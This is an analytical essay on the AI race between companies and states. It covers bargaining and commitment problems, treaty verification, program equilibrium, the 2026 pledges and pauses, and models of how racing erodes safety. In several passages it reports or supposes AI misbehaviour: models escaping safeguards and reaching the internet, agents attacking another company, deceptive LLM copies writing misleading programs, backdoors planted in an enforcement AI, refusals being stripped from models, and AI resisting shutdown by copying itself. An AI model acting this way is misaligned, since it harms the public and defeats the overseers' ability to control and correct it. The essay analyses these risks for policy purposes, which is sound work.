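The example so far assumes that the declining side values a thousand units a thousand times as much as one. Suppose instead that it has logarithmic utility and cares equally about both periods. If it loses a war, it is left with 0.1 units in each period. As before, later output is 1,000 units, the chance of winning now is 50%, and war destroys half of everything.

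With linear utility, the declining side should fight unless it expects about 25% of later output. With logarithmic utility, it should keep the peace if it expects as little as 0.16%. Its own strength would secure 10%, so it should fight only if it had at least a 91% chance of winning.

Diminishing marginal utility therefore makes peace much easier, but the declining side must be confident of getting its small share. If it expects its rival to leave it with only 0.1 later, the same as if it had lost a war, it should fight now whenever its chance of winning is above 23%. To avoid an attack, the leading side might not need to promise its rivals anything close to an equal split, but it would need to convince them that they won't end up with almost nothing. Even that might not reassure rivals whose leaders care mainly about rank or power.

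### What the two sides could agree on

The rivals could agree on their shares before either knows who will pull ahead. But as with the Windfall Clause, the side that pulls ahead would want to withdraw.

Fearon suggests that a rising country could get around this by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rival never becomes too weak to defend its share. In the example with linear utility, where war destroys half of everything, the deal would hold if the declining side kept a 25% chance of winning a later war instead of 10%. The rising side would end up with 75% of later output instead of 90%, still far more than the 25% it could expect from a war now. European powers once did something similar with land. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. With AI, the leader might hand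 over chips, power stations or a copy of its best model.

Such transfers take months or years, because chips must be shipped and data centres built. An intelligence explosion could shift the balance of power before the chips arrived, and Powell shows that a deal is sure to fail if power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, compares giving a rival money with giving it technology. In their model, a leader and a laggard do research over many periods, and each discovery may have harmful side effects for both. The leader would like to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. If it pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the leader will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard who foresees this won't agree.

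Sharing some discoveries works better because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. In return, the laggard promises not to pursue the most dangerous technology. When the prize for coming first is large, a deal is possible in the model only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager compare this kind of deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy and agree not to build bombs. About forty countries could build them, but only nine have, partly because allies' security guarantees also helped. With AI, it might be harder to find something useful to share that doesn't also help the laggard build the dangerous system.

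Rivals who want different things can gain more from a deal than rivals who want the same thing. Suppose A has satiable values and gets a fraction c/(c + 1) of everything it could want from c units of resources. B has linear values, so every unit is worth the same to it. If they enter a winner-take-all contest for 1,000 units with even odds, each can expect about half of what it wants, even if the contest destroys nothing. If they split the resources equally, A gets 99.8% of what it wants and B gets 50%. But if A takes 99 units and B takes 901, A still gets 99% and B gets 90.1%.

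Two parties who both have linear values and want incompatible things can't make this trade, because every unit one gains is a unit the other loses. But they can still avoid the damage of a war. Even A and B may have trouble agreeing, since A has reason to pretend it needs much more than 99 units. After the deal, A also has to be able to defend its 99 units from a neighbour with nine times as much.

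The rivals may also want to avoid the same disasters. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks such as misuse and loss of control to a series of game-theoretic models of the race. As these risks build up, they could give both sides a reason to cooperate to keep the technology from spreading.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

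Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them as independent countries. They recommend that the United States consider this for its own benefit, since a rival that believed this assurance would have less reason to attack first.

Countries often show that they mean what they say by doing something expensive. Before a war, for example, a government may mobilise its army to show that it is willing to fight. But expensive gestures are a poor way to show restraint. An aggressive government might spend even more than a peaceful one to look peaceful, because it has more to gain if its rivals leave it alone until it is strong enough to attack them.

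An American president could stake his reputation on a public promise to China. But voters might not punish him for breaking it if America gained, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish him. The government could instead put valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, though the deposit would have to be enormous. If world output grew a thousandfold, losing a deposit worth half of today's output would cost only 0.05% of later output.

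Officials who sincerely make a promise today may also change their minds once they could have anything they wanted, and their successors may not honor the promise. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy could help a little, because rivals could keep checking whether American aims had changed. But false assurances are easy to give, and the rivals might discover that they were false only after losing the power to respond.

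Patell and Guest conclude that it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage, but several weaker measures together might reassure one that was unsure. The measures need to last only as long as the danger does, so a rival that expected to catch up within five years would not need a permanent guarantee.

### Checking chips and data centres

Each side would need a way to check whether the other was keeping the deal. Under a treaty that limits advanced AI, inspectors could count chips, monitor data centres' electricity use and examine the largest training runs. They would have to confirm that known AI systems obeyed the limits and that no secret ones existed. Patell and Guest consider both tasks difficult. A country may not want inspectors to see how its best systems work, because they could take the methods home. To rule out secret systems,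 inspectors might need to track most of the powerful chips in the country.

Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a deal gives each side half of the surplus, successful cheating wins all of it, and getting caught leads to a war worth 25% of it to each side. If each side's utility is linear in its share, cheating is better on average than complying only if the chance of getting away with it is more than one in three. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a secret project in any given year, a project that takes three years will escape only one time in eight. But if better methods let the cheater finish in a year, as they might during an intelligence explosion, the project will escape half the time, and inspections that were good enough at today's pace of progress will no longer deter cheating.

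Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is especially ill-suited to arms control. Military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same machines, so a thorough inspection would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware or carry a watermark. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and to markets that would otherwise exclude them.

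This could be useful for drones or targeting software, but it would be less useful for a general system that helps with every kind of research. A country could use an openly civilian AI to design a weapon that contains no AI. Patell and Guest say their own proposals share this weakness.

Chips could do some of the checking. Engineers have proposed security devices that would keep a chip from running certain kinds of AI or breaking rules both sides had approved. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that a flexible version might take several years to develop. Both governments would also have to trust whoever made the devices, and neither would want to rely on the other's factories.

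AI might also help with the problem of private information. Two governments could let a system they both trusted study their military secrets, report only each side's chance of winning, and then delete what it had learned. In 1904, such a report might have persuaded Russia to compromise without revealing Japan's plans. It would not solve a commitment problem, because a side that learned it had a good chance of winning now and none in five years would still have a reason to fight now.

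### Machines that enforce the treaty

The rivals could try to build AI that refuses to break the treaty, instead of checking each other's AI. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents developers already write to describe how their systems should behave. An AI system would then refuse to help with an attack that threatened another country's survival, even if its own government ordered it to.

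At present this would guarantee little. Users regularly find ways around the refusals that developers train into their systems, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove those refusals. The government could also order a new system without the rule, unless each existing system refused to help build a successor that lacked it. Patell and Guest find that kind of refusal worrying, because people may need to change an AI's goals to correct a dangerous mistake. The same method could also make bad rules permanent.

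In a more ambitious version, the rivals would jointly build a single AI system to enforce the deal. It might control enough chips, robots or weapons to stop either side from breaking the agreement. The system would be the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack, so whether the deal held would no longer depend on which side later became stronger.

Both sides would have to be sure that the AI enforcing their deal was sound. Engineers can't yet reliably predict from a large AI system's weights what it will do in a new situation. The side with better AI could plant a backdoor that the other side's experts would fail to find, and the weaker side would know this. Even if nobody cheated, the system might have learned aims that neither side intended, and by then it would be powerful enough to overrule them both. The rivals would also have to finish it before one of them pulled far ahead, because afterwards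 the leader would have little reason to give up its power to it. In that sense, the proposal depends on the rivals already having a fairly strong agreement.

### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have studied a simpler kind of binding promise using the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

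In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that players submit computer programs that can read each other before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by replacing only their own program. The programs let each player make a promise that depends on the other's promise and can't be broken afterwards, which two governments can't do.

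Comparing the programs' text is fragile, since a single extra space in one would lead both to defect. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied more flexible programs, including one that defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof. If there were a proof that both would cooperate, both would find it and do so. This means the statement "both will cooperate" is true if it is provable. The logician Martin Löb showed that when someone can prove this about a statement, they can also prove the statement itself, so the proof that the programs are searching for exists.

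Another program seems friendlier because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. But by the same reasoning, two copies of it can prove that they will both defect, so they do. People writing a treaty into software could easily choose this seemingly friendlier rule and get the worse result.

### How language models behave in these games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write such programs. They first showed models 239 human-written programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. An error rate of one in eight would be far too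 high for a treaty between nuclear powers, though current models are well ahead of these.

In a second experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, and could rewrite them after seeing the opponent's last version. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player.

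The deceptive copies tried to exploit weaknesses more often and wrote misleading programs, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. The honest copies lost some points to the others, but their scores didn't collapse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate which type would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the coin game, the copies that simply maximised their score took over.

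So visible code made cooperation possible but didn't ensure it. After the first round, the programs also relied less on reading each other's code and more on the opponent's past moves. Rivals can learn from past moves when they meet many times for small stakes, but a country that loses its independence when a rival breaks a deal can't apply what it learned to the next one.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 standard games without shared code. The models played competitive games in similar ways, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between generations. GPT-5 Nano is a small, cheap model, so its score may be a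 poor guide to how OpenAI's most capable systems behave.

Google's newest models cooperated in a repeated game until the last round, when the other player could no longer punish them, and then always defected, as Fearon expects a rising state to do. Anthropic's best models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when a purely selfish player would defect. A government could not safely rely on either result, because its rival could train a model to behave differently or replace it with the next generation. Cooperation in low-stakes games also doesn't show what an AI would do if its controller ordered it to break a treaty.

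### What binding promises would not solve

The programs in these experiments are short, and both players can read the ones that will run. A powerful AI system consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. A government could show its rival one system and use another, or keep a secret system to act after the treaty's official one had cooperated. Program equilibrium is therefore a better model for a simple, closely watched mechanism, such as software that releases chips when both sides meet their obligations, than for a whole country.

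Even if rivals could commit perfectly to a deal, they would still have to settle on which one. In Fearon's example, any split of $100 that gives each country at least $31 is better for both than fighting. If one country's AI could bind itself to reject anything below $69, the other country's best response would be to accept $31, so each would want to bind itself first. If both did so at about the same time, they would fight, even though each was trying to get a better peace. Faster AI would give each country less time to notice what the other was doing.

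An AI that can make a promise binding can do the same for a threat. A government's threat to destroy a rival's cities over a trade dispute isn't very believable, because carrying it out would be terrible for that government too. The threat would be more believable if a machine were certain to carry it out. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats credibility as important for both peaceful agreements and threats. Binding threats matter especially for people with satiable values. They have little reason to compete for resources, but someone who threatened to create great suffering could still demand a lot from them.

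Clifton discusses a proposal to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra aim that it would protect as strongly as the things its controllers really care about. A blackmailer might then threaten that goal instead of people, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. For this to work, the blackmailer would have to believe that the AI cared about the surrogate goal, and having the goal must not make the AI easier to blackmail. An AI could also commit to never giving in to threats, which would make threatening it pointless if the blackmailer learned of the commitment in time. But a blackmailer who had already committed to carrying out the threat would do so anyway.

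## Have those who control the most advanced AI cooperated so far?

Rivals often fail to cooperate because none can bind itself to keep its word. During 2026, the companies and governments that control the most advanced AI made many promises of restraint, but hardly any that someone else could enforce. Most were statements, which are easy to make and break. A few companies also stopped work they had wanted to do, which is better evidence of how they might behave later.

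### Promises and pauses by AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As with the Windfall Clause, the pledge was easiest to make while the company didn't expect to have to keep it soon.

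In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They could not commit their employers to anything, but two months later Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

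Amodei proposed slowing progress without stopping it. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could report incidents and check whether a company followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

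Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It gives up some secrecy and probably faces some embarrassment, but loses little development time. The other two steps would take far more time, and both depend on rivals. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily held back a model. A company that delays only when it sees a problem in its own model gives its rivals no assurance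 that it will wait when they do.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause set it back against competitors, and it didn't require rivals to pause first. But any company has selfish reasons to stop when its own system escapes, since it could face lawsuits, lose customers or suffer the next attack itself. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI will give up some time after a scare, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so to make others safer.

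### What Anthropic gave up in November

Anthropic's next step is more informative because no accident seems to have forced it. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

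The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. Amodei also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

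The actual loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites notes in which Amodei says that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay. But Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, and they rose by more than 10% on the day it was made. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so we can't infer much about the delay from the rise, but investors clearly didn't panic.

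Anthropic's rivals did not all slow down with it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which mocks Amodei's proposals, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had presumably trained them before then, so the releases don't prove that it was exploiting anyone's pause, but they do show that a company that waits can't count on the others to wait too.

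Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than any before, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even this short delay would be effective against a runaway loop, because people would have some time to review each model before it helped build the next.

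The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per model generation hopelessly small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he now likens the offer to slowing to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. The waits would then add 84 days in total. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. Anthropic has therefore adopted on its own only a small part of what it thinks everyone should do.

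### Why the companies ask for laws

Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei argues that self-regulation can't be enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He wants developers to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and regulators to be able to block training or release. The law he proposes would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and would hold back models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities.

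OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improve. They also want common standards, so that companies don't fall behind by taking time to test their systems. According to Reece, they would also like Anthropic to follow OpenAI in publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figure would give rivals some idea of how quickly a company was advancing.

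These requests make sense for companies that would rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone, because a law would help them all. The requests also make sense for leading companies that want to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video startup, makes this accusation in the Freedom Bunker article, and adds that Amodei says nothing about who would keep the regulators honest. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, so they wouldn't burden most startups, though they would burden a small company that was about to catch up.

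Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices even without a law. He tells people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He points out that a company could set an example from second place.

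Amodei also does not want to cooperate with everyone. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that a pause is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supports three bills to tighten restrictions on exports of chips and other technology. His plan therefore combines restraint among American companies with an effort to hold China back, which makes it less risky for those companies to slow down.

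Congress had not passed any of this into law by early December. According to The Business Times, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made a law more likely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban superintelligence permanently.

### The White House Accord

The broadest agreement among American companies so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the accord voluntary. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

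The accord's main advantage is that it includes companies that disagree about slowing down. If Meta and Google let auditors in, Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to fear that openness will put them at a disadvantage. Auditors could also collect the information that a later law would need. But the accord does not require any company to delay a model, so the companies gave up little by signing and could comply fully while racing as fast as they liked.

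### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

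The Chinese and U.S. accounts of the agreement differ slightly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement calls the subject artificial intelligence.

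Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has given the most detail about what the talks are for. After the September meeting, he said he wanted a shared understanding of major dangers such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups (Now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). In November, he added that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

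It is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as a future event.

The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should guard against AI's security risks together and make sure that AI always remained under human control. Bessent claimed the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

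No written statement from the summit includes Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on particular military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, and it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance. Xi had already agreed with Biden in 2024 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such commitments are easy to accept because neither government wants a machine to start a war on its behalf.

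Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was surprising because he had argued that regulation would help China win, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would exist. At the same press conference, Trump repeated that the winner of the AI race "wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The article quotes Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

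On 16 November, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

China shows little sign of slowing down either. At a Hong Kong forum held after the November essays by Amodei and by Altman and Brockman, several Chinese experts rejected their call for slower development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that development matters most. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred to follow civil aviation, which has safety standards and mandatory incident reporting but still develops new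 aircraft. The experts supported cooperating with America on safety. They don't speak for Xi, but their position leaves hardly any room for a deal on slowing development, though it does leave room for one on testing and accidents.

### Three older attempts at restraint

Governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before, with very different results.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on whether American disarmament or international control should come first. The United States also wanted to stop any country from vetoing the punishment of violators. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on its own bomb while only the United States knew how to build one. Less than three weeks after Bernard Baruch presented the plan, the United States set off an atomic bomb in a widely publicised test at Bikini Atoll,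 so Soviet leaders could see that it was still improving the weapon it was offering to give up.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better since it came into force in 1970. Inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. America both protected and pressured its allies, and helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty didn't stop everyone. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, inspectors didn't discover Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

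Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, nearly all of the weaker countries have kept their promise, while the five still have their weapons. The nuclear powers could punish weaker countries for breaking the agreement, but those countries had no similar way to make the nuclear powers disarm.

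The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons but set up no inspections. The United States had already abandoned its biological weapons in 1969, which meant giving up fairly little because it had a large nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

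The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for AI. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, just as a data centre that trains a military system looks much like one that trains a chatbot. Some Soviet scientists assumed that America was cheating too. America had in fact stopped, but a treaty without inspections couldn't reassure them of that.

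### Does restraint now predict restraint later?

There is a reasonable case for optimism. Two of the leading companies gave up development time when their rivals were close behind, and at least one did so without being forced to by an accident. Amodei's main competitor responded to his promise on evaluators with a matching one. The American and Chinese governments went from trade talks to an incident channel and a promise of joint guardrails in about two months. Early steps like these can lead to further cooperation. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline for emergencies, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Five years after that, they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

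The race itself may also cause some of the current recklessness. Anthropic's February policy made a pause depend on having a significant lead, which a company that had already won would have. If companies cut corners mainly because they fear each other, a winner with no close rival might be more careful than any of them is today.

But everyone in this record was trying to avoid a danger to themselves. A runaway AI could hurt Americans and Chinese alike, and an escaped model hurts the company that built it. Cooperation of this kind doesn't require anyone to care how well the others do. A side with a secure lead and full control of its AI might have nothing left to fear from the other side's mistakes or anger, and would then lose its current reasons for restraint. None of the 2026 promises is about who gets the surplus, either. The nearest thing to such a promise was OpenAI's profit cap, which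 the company abandoned before there was a windfall to share.

The historical cases support the same conclusion. The Baruch Plan is the only one of the three in which a single country had already won a race and offered to give up what it had gained, though as the plan's last step. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal deal can last for decades, but mostly on the stronger side's terms. Both precedents suggest that a winner would cooperate where it would lose little of its advantage.

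The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence that rivals will share warnings and safety methods than that a winner would share power or wealth. The evidence that a winner would share those would be stronger if a leader gave a rival something that made it harder to dominate, such as chips or a copy of a good model. American officials have allowed limited sales of older chips to China under licence, but in November they were closing off access to better ones.

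## How much risk is it worth taking to come first?

A government or company will accept more danger in a race if it thinks coming first is worth more. That belief can cause harm before anyone has won, because a developer that badly wants to win, or fears that a rival will, has a reason to skip tests and release systems it doesn't understand.

### How racing makes people more likely to lose control

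Most models of AI races are about one kind of disaster, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and nobody can stop it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the system could harm people without being hostile, simply by using resources they need, much as engineers who build a dam may flood an anthill. Switching it off might not work. Being switched off would frustrate almost any aim, so a very capable system would have reason to copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

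Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a framework from Carlsmith to explain how racing adds to this danger. Development is safe as long as the most capable system stays within the range that people know how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and tests show how close the latest system is to its edge. But a worrying test result helps little if the developer carries on anyway. If a race doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI.

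People who favour racing reply that researchers learn more about safety from more capable systems, and that future AI may do much of the safety research, so slowing down would slow safety too. This is a good point about technical research, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers in a close race to use most of their AI labour to get further ahead. They also list dangers that technical research alone can't remove, such as misuse by the people in control, a preventive war, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI that nobody intended as a whole. A country could therefore win the race, keep its AI obedient and still face a catastrophe.

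### A race in which speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Bova and colleagues added a Windfall Clause to this model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0.

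Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to that team, because this is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

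The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the other team's is 0. If enmity is only 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the risk falls to 20%, and the expected payoffs rise to 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the other team. The losing team's expected payoff is then three times what the leader's was when enmity was 1, although both teams are as capable as before.

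The average risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table shows the results of the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* for teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
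| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. Risk also depends on how widely capabilities vary. If they ranged up to 2 instead of 1, precautions would decide fewer races, and the risk for two hostile teams that knew both capabilities would fall from 67% to 42%. Halving the teams' enmity would also lower it to 42%.

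Enmity is high if the winner will dominate everyone else permanently, and low if the loser will soon catch up or share in a large surplus. In the model, each team decides only once and knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A team that underestimated the danger would take more risk than the formula implies.

### When would a country prefer to pause?

Advocates of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a game in which a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does.

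To account for catastrophic risks, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. The order of the four payoffs stays the same, so racing is still the better choice. They lower only this payoff, but a country that races alone also cuts corners and might lose control. If this risk lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3, the payoff when both hold back, the game would become a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Each country would then want to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence resembles a stag hunt.

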